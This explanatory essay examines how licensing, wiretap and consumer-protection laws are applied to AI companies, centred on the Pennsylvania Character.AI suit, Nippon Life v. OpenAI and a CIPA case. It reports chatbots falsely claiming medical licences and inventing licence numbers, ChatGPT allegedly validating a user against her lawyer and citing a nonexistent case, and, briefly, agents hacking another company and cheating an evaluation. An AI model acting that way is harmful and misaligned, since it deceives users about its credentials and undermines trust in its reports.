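# Using Older Statutes Against AI Companies: Licensing, Wiretap, Consumer-Protection, Unfair-Competition and Cost-Recovery Law

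## How a statute written before AI can reach an AI product

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. The board alleges that a character billed as a "doctor of psychiatry" gave a state investigator an invalid Pennsylvania licence number, and it wants a court to order the company to stop practising medicine unlawfully. The suit is based on the state's Medical Practice Act, a law about human doctors, according to the law-firm blog Health Law Advisor.

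Plaintiffs are suing the companies that build and sell AI under statutes that predate modern AI. Five kinds matter most: professional licensing laws, wiretap laws, consumer-protection statutes, California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and recovery statutes, which let a government make whoever caused a harm repay the public money spent on it. The plaintiffs include private individuals and US state attorneys general, who can sue companies on the public's behalf. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026), at least eight states were suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under consumer-protection laws by mid-October 2026. California's attorney general sued the company in November over its safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The government of British Columbia, Canada, has also sued OpenAI in California,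 over a mass shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

### The gap in AI legislation

Plaintiffs turn to old statutes partly because there are few new ones. Congress has passed no general AI safety law. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Two days later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had come out of committee but none had reached the House floor.

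The proposals have since become more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were before Congress on December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to litigation, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three would displace stronger state laws.

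Several states have passed their own laws. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break.

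A second California law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, goes further. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after "receiving tips from ChatGPT", according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law limits how long minors may use a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. A California State Senate press release, issued before the signing, also lists mandatory independent audits and a right for families to sue over certain violations.

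Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. The act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on those who develop or use "high-risk" AI systems. The AI company xAI challenged it, the US Department of Justice joined the challenge, and on April 27, 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Seventeen days later the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Companies that use automated tools in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters must now notify people, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, and offer human review on request, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

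Those duties begin on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says xAI's lawsuit could delay them. A separate Colorado act on chatbot safety starts the same day. The state attorney general published draft rules for both in August, and business groups were still pressing him to revise them in late October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. AI statutes in other states cover less. Utah has had one since May 2024, with administrative fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Nebraska and Idaho have passed chatbot disclosure laws that begin in July 2027.

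So the gap is partial, and the new laws displace little of the older law. SB 243 exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, and Colorado's replacement act deals with decisions about individuals. Neither covers a company's advertising about the safety of its models. SB 243 also makes its remedies cumulative, so a plaintiff can use it alongside any other law. A violation of Colorado's new act counts as a deceptive trade practice, and the attorney general enforces the act through the older Colorado Consumer Protection Act.

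Older statutes are also attractive because they are already in force, and the offices that enforce them already have staff and investigative powers. Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor* adds that Congress may find it harder to displace general licensing rules than laws aimed at AI. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), drawing on a law firm's analysis, reports that attorneys general are concentrating on companies that overstate what their products can do, and on products marketed as replacements for doctors, lawyers or financial advisers.

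### From general words to a particular product

An old statute can apply to a new technology because legislators usually prohibit conduct and describe it in general terms. A ban on deceptive business practices, for example, does not list the media in which a business might deceive someone. The plaintiff must therefore show that what happened falls within the words of the statute and that it was the company's doing, since a chatbot itself cannot be sued.

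Both steps leave room for dispute. If a chatbot claims to be a psychiatrist, has anyone "practised medicine", or has a company published interactive fiction? If a software vendor transcribes a customer's phone call to a business, is the vendor eavesdropping, or is it closer to supplying the business with a tool, like a tape recorder? Legislators can settle such questions by amending the text. Oregon did so with a law, effective January 2026, that bars any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. Where no legislature has acted, a judge has to decide what decades-old words cover, and a company may fairly object that it had little warning of how the judge would rule.

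### The four parts of a statute

A statute of this kind determines who may sue, what conduct it covers, whether the plaintiff must prove harm, and what the court can order.

Who may sue often matters most. Some statutes leave enforcement to the government, while others also contain a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue. Colorado's replacement act doesn't create a private right of action, so a person who thinks a company has broken the act cannot sue under it but can complain to the attorney general, who decides whether to pursue the case. SB 243 does let injured people sue. Companies can expect more suits under a statute like this, because an attorney general has a limited budget and other priorities, while private lawyers will bring any case that pays. National Law Review, a legal news site, called SB 243's private right of action "a game-changer" in light of California's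 experience with private wiretap suits.

In an ordinary damages claim, the plaintiff must prove how much he or she lost and recovers that amount. Statutory damages are a fixed sum per violation, and the plaintiff does not have to prove the amount of harm. SB 243 combines the two by requiring the plaintiff to have suffered some injury and then awarding actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user who lost $200 through a single violation would receive $1,000. One such claim is hardly worth a lawyer's time, but if 100,000 users could each prove one violation and some injury, the company would owe at least $100 million.

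A civil penalty is also a sum per violation, but the money goes to the government. Under Colorado's replacement act it can reach $20,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The total depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which could be a product, a user or a single message. The version of California's SB 1119 before legislators in July 2026 specified the unit, setting penalties "per child" of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

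An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing something. A company that disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. For a company with billions in revenue, an injunction can be more serious than having to pay money, since it may require changing the product.

The table shows the usual position for each family of statutes, though states differ in the details. The wiretap row describes the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA), the wiretap and eavesdropping law that plaintiffs use most against AI products.

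| Family | Who may sue | Conduct that triggers it | Must the plaintiff prove harm? | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing laws | Mainly licensing boards and state attorneys general | Unauthorized practice (doing work reserved for licensed professionals) or holding out (presenting oneself as one) | Usually not | Injunction; fines in some states |
| Wiretap laws (CIPA) | The person whose conversation it was | Intercepting or recording a private conversation without the required consent | Not under the statute, though federal courts require a concrete injury | Statutory damages; injunction |
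| Consumer-protection statutes | State attorneys general; in most states consumers too | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Government usually not; consumers usually yes | Injunction, civil penalties, refunds |
| California's UCL | Public prosecutors; private persons who lost money or property | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Government no; private plaintiffs must show the loss | Injunction and restitution; civil penalties only in government suits |
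| Recovery statutes | A government | Wrongdoing connected with a product that causes disease or injury | Yes, but across a population | Repayment of public spending |

Unlike the other statutes, cost-recovery statutes center on harm, and they make it easier to prove for many people at once. British Columbia passed Canada's first in 1997, against tobacco companies, and introduced a broader bill in 2024. Lawson Lundell's *B.C. Government Introduces Bill 12* describes how the bill would work. The government would have to prove that the defendant breached a duty to people who used or might be exposed to a product, that the product can cause or contribute to disease, injury or loss, and that it was offered in the province. The court would then presume the defendant liable unless the defendant showed that its breach did not contribute to the use of the product or to the harm. The government could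 also certify its own spending, and the certificate would be conclusive proof of the amount, according to McCarthy Tétrault, a firm that defends companies against such claims.

### The course of a civil case

A civil case begins with a complaint, the document in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the laws the defendant has supposedly broken. Filing a complaint does not prove its allegations. No judge has assessed them, and the plaintiff has chosen the most damaging chat logs and left out the rest.

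The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would break the law. If the judge denies the motion, the plaintiff may go on to look for evidence, but the court has not found that the company did anything wrong. If the judge grants it, the claim fails as written, though judges often let the plaintiff correct the complaint and try again. Most of the law on old statutes and AI comes from this stage, because questions such as whether a chatbot can "practise medicine" are largely about the meaning of words, and a judge can answer them before anyone has testified.

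A plaintiff who fears damage while the case is pending can ask for a temporary injunction covering that period. To grant one, a judge generally has to think that the plaintiff is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair later. The judge makes this prediction from limited evidence and may reach the opposite conclusion after trial.

The next stage is discovery, the gathering of evidence, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. An AI company may have to hand over internal safety tests, messages between engineers and records of what staff knew about a problem before the public did. Court orders keep much of this material confidential. But discovery is expensive, and embarrassing material tends to come out at trial, so a company that has lost its motion to dismiss has a strong reason to settle. After discovery,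 either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the important facts are not in real dispute.

Few cases reach trial. At trial, a judge or jury decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not. A court finds a defendant liable only after that decision or at summary judgment. A trial court's reading of a statute does not bind other courts, but an appeals court's reading binds the courts below it, so a single appellate ruling can matter more than a dozen trial-court rulings.

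Most of the remaining cases end in settlement, an agreement to drop the suit in exchange for money, promises or both. The defendant typically admits nothing, and the legal question stays open for the next plaintiff. Governments often insist that a judge enter the terms as a court order, so that the court can penalize a later breach.

### Negligence and product liability

Many of the same complaints also include claims for negligence and product liability, which rest mainly on law that judges have developed case by case. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Product liability depends on whether the product's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate. Causation is usually the hard part to prove in both. When a user has died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, the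 defence will point to everything else in that person's life.

A licensing board does not have to prove harm. If the law forbids presenting oneself as a licensed doctor, doing so is a violation whether or not a patient was hurt. But the remedy may do nothing for people who were hurt, which is one reason plaintiffs plead several theories together. These theories can overlap within a single complaint. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but its complaint also alleges that the chatbot is defective by design, which is the language of a product-liability case.

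## Laws against practising medicine or law without a licence

Licensing laws usually forbid both practising without a licence and holding oneself out as a licensed professional, and a person can do either without the other. An unlicensed man who hangs a doctor's nameplate on his door but never sees a patient has held himself out as a doctor. A neighbour who diagnoses illnesses for a fee, but admits she never went to medical school, has practised medicine.

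A chatbot can generate text that presents it as a licensed professional (holding out) or gives professional advice (practising), but the plaintiff has to attribute the conduct to a company. For holding out, this depends largely on where the words came from. A company that advertises its product as a doctor has made the claim itself. If a user wrote the chatbot's profile, the company can reply that the user made the claim. If the model invented a credential in answer to a question, nobody at the company chose the words, although the company built and runs the system that produced them. For practising, there is little doubt that the company's model composed the advice, and the dispute is over whether a business that supplies such software is itself giving the advice.

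Falsely claiming a licence is also easier to prove than practising without one. A transcript and the state's register are enough to show that a claimed licence is false. To prove unlicensed practice, the plaintiff also needs a workable definition of medicine or law, and the existing definitions are old and very broad.

### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

Pennsylvania's suit is mainly about a chatbot holding itself out as a doctor, although the state calls the offence the unlawful practice of medicine. The state's evidence is a single conversation. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with his government email address and searched for "psychiatry". The many results included a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry.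 You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The character brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

The character, Emilie, then claimed that it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered with Britain's General Medical Council. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which the state says is not valid. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026. The state does not identify anyone who relied on the character or was harmed.

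The case rests on two provisions of the Medical Practice Act. Section 422.10 forbids anyone other than a medical doctor to practise medicine, to purport to practise it, or to "hold forth" as authorized to practise it, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in any other way. Section 422.38 makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or to "attempt to offer to practice" it, without a valid licence. The same section lets the State Board of Medicine ask a court for an injunction without showing that anyone was injured, and the court must grant one if it finds a violation.

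The state specifically alleges that the character used the title of psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. A judge could accept both allegations without deciding whether talking about depression with a chatbot is medicine. AP's *Pennsylvania sues AI company saying its chatbots illegally hold themselves out as licensed doctors* (2026) suggested that the suit could raise the larger question of whether AI can practise medicine or only regurgitates material from the internet, but the court may never have to answer it.

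Character Technologies could argue that the Act's injunction power does not cover holding forth. Section 422.38, which grants that power, mentions practising and offering to practise, but holding forth appears only in section 422.10. The state treats everything on the section 422.10 list as a form of unauthorized practice, which would bring it within the injunction power. The company's argument would probably not end the case, because the invitation to book an assessment looks like an offer to practise.

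Attributing the violation to the company may be the more serious difficulty. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* describes Emilie as a user-created character, and users have made more than 18 million characters. The state argues that the company practises medicine "by allowing" a character to talk to the public while posing as a doctor, but neither provision mentions allowing someone else to do so. A user may well have written the profile line, but the company's own model generated the licence number during the conversation, so the number ties the company to the violation more closely than the profile line does.

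Character Technologies has responded publicly that its characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying", and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. The argument has some force, since an actor who plays a surgeon on television does not break the Medical Practice Act. But the analogy weakens once an audience member describes his own symptoms and the actor, in character, offers him an assessment and a licence number. Alston & Bird doubts in *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) that the disclaimers will outweigh such specific claims about credentials. Neither provision makes an exception for a false claim accompanied by a disclaimer, so the company would have to persuade the court that a character labelled as fictional does not "hold forth" at all.

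In June 2026 a reporter repeated the state's experiment on other companies' popular companion and role-playing services (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). Characters on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers. One on Talkie gave "12345". The Replika character at first declined to give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider, but it supplied a number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

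Kindroid explained that a model playing a physician makes up a licence number just as it would make up a patient's history, and that the model has no access to the medical board's register. This describes the technology accurately, but it is a weaker defence under a statute that applies whether or not the false claim was deliberate. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told the same reporter that she was not convinced the disclaimers register with users, who often enter their symptoms into a chatbot much as they would into a search engine.

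The state seeks only a "cease and desist" order, not money, and does not specify what the company would have to change. Health Law Advisor reads the suit as an attempt to stop the company from offering any characters that purport to be health professionals, which would go well beyond stopping characters from giving licence numbers. The Commonwealth Court has issued no reported ruling, so the state's account of the conversation and its reading of the Act remain allegations.

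### Warnings from state attorneys general

California's attorney general took a broader position more than a year earlier, telling companies in a January 2025 health care advisory that AI cannot practise medicine in the state. Alston & Bird explain that California licenses only human professionals and bars corporations and other "artificial legal entities" from practising medicine. On this reading, a company cannot solve the problem by improving its product or applying for a licence. An advisory is only an attorney general's opinion of what existing statutes mean, and courts need not follow it. It still matters as a warning because the same office can sue and plead a licensing violation as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

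A group of 42 attorneys general (2025) from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote on December 9, 2025 to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character Technologies. Most of the letter concerns "sycophantic" outputs, which flatter or agree with users to win their approval, and "delusional" ones, which are false or likely to mislead. In the letter's one sentence on licensing, the attorneys general told the companies that providing mental health advice without a licence is illegal, citing statutes from Arizona, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Kentucky, and added that it can deter people from seeking help from real professionals.

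That sentence is too broad as a summary of the law, because friends and clergy give advice about grief or anxiety every day without breaking a licensing statute. A court would have to decide when a chatbot's reply stops resembling a friend's and becomes the professional service that a particular statute describes, and the letter offers no test for this. The letter requests 16 safeguards, including safety tests before release, permanent on-screen warnings and independent audits, with a commitment from each company by January 16, 2026. None of the safeguards mentions licences or credentials. The licensing claim seems to have been included mainly to add to the list of laws a company might be breaking. Some attorneys general have since pleaded unlicensed advice as an unfair business practice, which avoids some of the difficulty over definitions.

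Legislators have mostly targeted chatbots that falsely claim professional credentials. California passed AB 489, a law on chatbots that impersonate licensed health professionals, according to Health Law Advisor. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the CHATBOT Act in March 2026. It would forbid companies to imply that a chatbot holds a licence in health care, law, accounting, finance or several other fields, and both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and affected individuals could enforce the ban.

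### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The leading case about practising without a licence, as opposed to holding oneself out as licensed, concerns law. On March 4, 2026, an American insurance company with a Japanese parent sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. The company was the opponent of a ChatGPT user, rather than a user who had received bad advice.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) stopped paying her benefits in November 2021 after deciding that she was no longer disabled, and she sued. In a January 2024 settlement, she accepted a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy, and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring the case again. A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement had rested on errors and omissions. He disagreed and told her that the case could not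 be reopened.

Nippon alleges that Dela Torre then uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and that ChatGPT replied that she was. By Nippon's account, she dismissed her lawyers and began using the chatbot to represent herself, and it produced a motion to reopen the case under Rule 60(b), the federal rule for setting aside a final judgment. It proposed two grounds: that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had seen some of the terms only afterwards. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

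By then she had filed a second lawsuit against two other companies, and she later added Nippon as a defendant. The insurer counts 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in the first case after her request to reopen it, followed by 44 motions and other requests in the second. It attributes them all to ChatGPT, partly because their formatting includes the same scales-of-justice icon as the chatbot's answers. One filing cites a 2013 decision that, according to Nippon, does not exist. When asked about the decision, ChatGPT gave the same citation and a summary.

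Nippon brings three claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI allegedly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement agreement.
- **Abuse of process.** She allegedly used court procedures to harass the insurer, and OpenAI helped her.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** OpenAI allegedly gave legal advice and drafted court papers through ChatGPT in violation of the Illinois Attorney Act.

The insurer wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other losses, and $10 million in punitive damages. The punitive sum is 33 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Nippon also seeks a declaration that OpenAI broke the Attorney Act and a permanent injunction against its practising law anywhere in Illinois, which could matter more to the company than the damages.

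OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May. It argued that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, is not a person, and cannot practise law or have the knowledge needed to interfere with a contract, according to Mealey's summary in *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre "was entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool" to represent herself, and that the judges in her cases should deal with any bad arguments, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. RTÉ reported that the company also said users agree not to rely on ChatGPT in place of professional advice. The motion was still pending on October 9, 2026, and no later ruling has surfaced.

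*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) accuses OpenAI of wanting the benefit of two conflicting descriptions of ChatGPT, as a boon to people without lawyers and as a mere predictor of words. Nippon has made the same argument, citing OpenAI's own report on an incident in which its agents hacked into another company. The report described the agents as "hyperfocused" and as taking deliberate action to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the two positions don't really conflict, at least as a matter of law, because a legal handbook can be very useful to a litigant without intending anything.

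Intent matters to the first two claims but hardly matters to the third, the licensing claim. Nippon itself says that under Illinois law, interference with a contract requires that the defendant knew of the contract and intentionally induced the breach. It argues that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre described the settlement to ChatGPT and because the company monitors how people use the product. If that is enough, OpenAI would count as knowing the terms of every contract that any user pastes into a chat. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* calls the first two claims more tractable because it says they require only that a flood of meritless filings be foreseeable. That understates what Nippon has to prove. The licensing claim doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, but Nippon must show that the statute covers OpenAI's conduct and that an insurer may enforce it.

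### Can a user's opponent sue?

The Illinois Attorney Act treats unlicensed practice of law as contempt of court. It allows complaints in any Circuit Court (the state's trial courts), and its remedies include injunctions, a civil penalty of up to $5,000 and "actual damages". The mention of damages helps Nippon, since damages normally go to an injured person, but the Act does not say which injured people may claim them.

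Where a statute has no provision on private suits, Illinois courts ask whether the plaintiff belongs to the class the legislature meant to protect and whether the injury is the kind it meant to prevent. They also ask whether a private suit would fit the statute's purpose and whether the statute would be ineffective without one. They apply the test strictly. In *Fisher v. Lexington Health Care* (1999), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let nursing-home employees sue under a statute it read as protecting the residents.

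Nippon's position resembles that of the employees. Licensing most obviously protects the client, and Dela Torre is not suing. Kalish cites an 1841 Illinois Supreme Court case, *Robb v. Smith*, which explained the limit on who may represent a litigant as protecting that litigant from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Nippon's best reply is that the rules also protect the courts, and those who have to appear in them, from incompetent filings. Nippon can at least point to a concrete loss, unlike the law firm that sued DoNotPay, a company that sold automated legal help. A federal judge in southern Illinois dismissed that suit in 2023 because the firm had not shown that the service had caused it any loss.

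Illinois also has the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish considers it the obvious fit, but Nippon did not plead it. The insurer is relying instead on an Illinois act written in the mid-1800s with unlicensed individuals in mind.

### Is it practice to draft for someone who represents herself?

If Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is allowed to sue, the court will have to decide whether ChatGPT's drafting counts as practising law. Illinois courts define the practice of law broadly. Nippon quotes a 1933 decision that includes preparing pleadings, managing lawsuits on behalf of clients and giving "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law. ChatGPT allegedly chose the legal grounds for Dela Torre's motion, wrote a statement of facts and assembled the document. Kalish argues that a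 human friend who did the same would clearly have broken the law, because the exemption for people who represent themselves covers only the litigant.

OpenAI answers that no friend was involved, and that Dela Torre had the right to write her own motion with whatever tools she liked. Nobody thinks the publisher of a form book practises law when a reader copies out a form, and the 1933 definition refers to "clients", which a publisher does not have. The difficulty is that a form book does not read the customer's correspondence and suggest an argument.

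A 1999 Texas case concerned a product between a form book and ChatGPT. Parsons Technology sold *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program with more than 100 legal forms, including wills and leases. It asked users questions, suggested suitable documents and adapted their text to the answers. A committee that the Texas Supreme Court appoints to police unlicensed practice sued the company. Parsons argued that practising law requires some personal contact with a client. A federal judge disagreed, found that the program went beyond a book of blank forms, and barred its sale in Texas, even though a notice told users to rely on their own judgment or consult a lawyer.

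A few months later, the Texas legislature amended the statute to exclude the sale of software and similar products from the practice of law, provided that they state clearly and conspicuously that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A federal appeals court then threw out the judgment. The decision therefore binds nobody, and neither it nor the amendment is Illinois law. Nippon can still use the reasoning, which applies more strongly to ChatGPT because it composes arguments, whereas the Parsons program filled in templates. But the Texas plaintiff was an official body with a clear right to sue, and the legislature changed the statute once the public noticed what it meant for a cheap consumer product.

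The FTC avoided the question of what counts as practising law when it brought a case against DoNotPay in 2024. The company had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its work. DoNotPay settled, and the order became final in early 2025. It required the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a human professional unless it has evidence. The order did not require DoNotPay to stop producing legal documents. Because this was a false-advertising case under federal consumer-protection law, it has no bearing on who may practise law in Illinois. But this approach has an advantage over a licensing suit as a model for regulators, because the company can keep selling the product and can make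 stronger claims for it if the evidence improves.

### Whose interests licensing protects

The usual defence of licensing is that clients and patients cannot judge professional work for themselves and may discover a mistake only when it is too late to fix. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) applies this reasoning to the Nippon case, arguing that licensing preserves standards and protects the public from abuse and fraud. Allegations of serious harm support this defence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, that he says led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Kraschnewski co-wrote a study, published in May 2026, in which physicians judged the diagnoses of common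 language models accurate about 76% of the time. She told White that the models' error rate was more than double an average doctor's.

Opponents of licensing argue that it also protects professionals from competition, and its history offers some support to both sides. The Illinois court in 1841 was worried about litigants with incompetent representatives. Other states saw little need for protection. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. Kalish links the later restrictions to the growth of corporations in the late 1800s, when companies began doing legal work without lawyers and became stronger competitors than any unlicensed individual had been. The Illinois act of 1917 belongs to that period.

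There is clear demand for cheap help. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release. For many of them the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. That is a better baseline than a good lawyer's work or, in judging a 76% success rate, a physician's. For a tenant with an eviction notice, an imperfect draft will often be better than a missed deadline.

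Dela Torre's case doesn't clearly support either side. Stanford Law School describes her as practically unrepresented, and finds some irony in an insurer with skilled lawyers seeking its costs from the maker of the only legal resource available to her. But she did have a lawyer, who correctly advised her that the case could not be reopened, and ChatGPT allegedly helped persuade her to reject that advice. Still, she was complaining about that lawyer's own work, and anyone in that position might reasonably want a second opinion. She needed one that was both cheap and correct, and a human lawyer would have charged for it.

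### What a company would have to change

A company can easily comply with a ban on false credentials. It can train its model not to claim a licence, block replies that contain licence numbers, and have a character drop the role when a user sincerely asks about its qualifications. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already behaved acceptably in the Pennsylvania test. The remaining work is to make refusals hold, since the Replika character's first refusal was sound but a single instruction from the user undid it. Screening 18 million user-written profiles for medical titles would take more effort, but automated filters can do most of it. Role-play would lose some realism, which few users would miss.

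A rule against holding out as a licensed professional also has limited benefit, because it removes one reason for misplaced trust but does not regulate the quality of the advice. Emilie could still discuss depression and medication with tens of thousands of people without giving a licence number. ChatGPT did not claim to be a doctor in the reporter's test, yet the Florida pastor blames it for his injury.

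A ban on practising law would cover ChatGPT's legal advice, but it would cover far too much of it. If a court granted the injunction Nippon wants and applied the 1933 definition, ChatGPT might have to refuse to draft an Illinois tenant's answer to an eviction suit, or to tell a worker whether the deadline for a claim has passed. The ban would apply even when the advice was good. If Dela Torre had asked ChatGPT whether she could reopen her case and it had replied that her signed release almost certainly prevented it, that reply would have been legal advice about her situation, and it would have saved Nippon $300,000. Free-speech protection for professional advice might narrow such an order, but a cautious company would probably start refusing questions long before a court settled the point.

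A company could also respond by changing its terms of service rather than its product. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America alleges that OpenAI changed its terms on October 29, 2025 to prohibit the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, and treats the earlier absence of a ban as a sign of complicity. Stanford Law School dates the change to October 2024, which would mean the ban was already in force when Dela Torre began using ChatGPT for her case in January 2025. Either way, a clause in the terms does not alter what the model writes. Texas's amendment similarly rewards a conspicuous label and gives a software company no reason to make its documents more accurate.

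Stanford's proposal would require safeguards in the product itself: hard-coded refusals to give tailored legal conclusions, records that let others review how the system reached an answer, and a notice of what information the system lacks about the court or the stage of the case. The notice would cost little to add and would have been useful to Dela Torre. Like the injunction, the refusals would block the correct answer along with the wrong one. The article is more persuasive in arguing that Nippon's facts belong in a product-liability case, where a court would ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the harm. That standard would let a company defend itself by showing that its legal answers are reliable, which is no defence to a charge of practising without a licence.

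## Wiretap laws and AI that listens to conversations

In January 2025, Eliza Taylor of Oakland, California, sued ConverseNow Technologies, whose AI assistants answer the phones at more than a thousand restaurants. She had phoned a Domino's to order a delivery. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave her name, address and credit card number. She alleges that ConverseNow recorded the call and that nobody had told her the company was on the line, not that the assistant got her order wrong or gave her bad advice.

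Her suit relies on CIPA, California's 1967 wiretap law. Congress passed a similar law, the federal Wiretap Act, in 1968. *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* (Loring, Ramsden and Lee, 2026) notes that California's legislators were thinking of people who physically tapped telephone lines. Both statutes are criminal laws, but private individuals can also sue under them. According to the paper, plaintiffs filed more wiretap suits over chatbots in 2025 than in the previous several years combined.

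### What the statutes forbid

California Penal Code section 631 covers four kinds of conduct:

- tapping a telephone line or instrument, or connecting to it without authorization
- reading a message, or trying to learn its contents, while it is in transit and without the consent of all parties
- using information obtained in either of those ways
- helping, employing or conspiring with someone else to do any of these things

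The last item can make a restaurant liable along with its vendor. Most AI cases, however, involve the ban on learning a message's contents while it is in transit, which has several elements.

"Contents," which the federal Act defines as any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, include Taylor's address but not the length of her call. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that intercepting a call under the federal Act means acquiring it while it is being transmitted, and judges often read "in transit" in section 631 the same way. Software that transcribes people as they speak easily meets this condition, while a vendor that opens a stored recording the next morning probably does not. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant acted deliberately and that at least one party did not consent.

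California Penal Code section 632 forbids using a device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential communication unless all parties consent. A conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Section 632.7 drops the confidentiality requirement for cellular and cordless calls. California added that section in 1992, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*.

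The federal Act restricts companies less. One party's consent is generally enough, so Domino's could agree to the interception without asking Taylor. That consent does not count if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). The Act also exempts providers of electronic communication services that intercept messages in the ordinary course of their business.

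### Who is a party to the call

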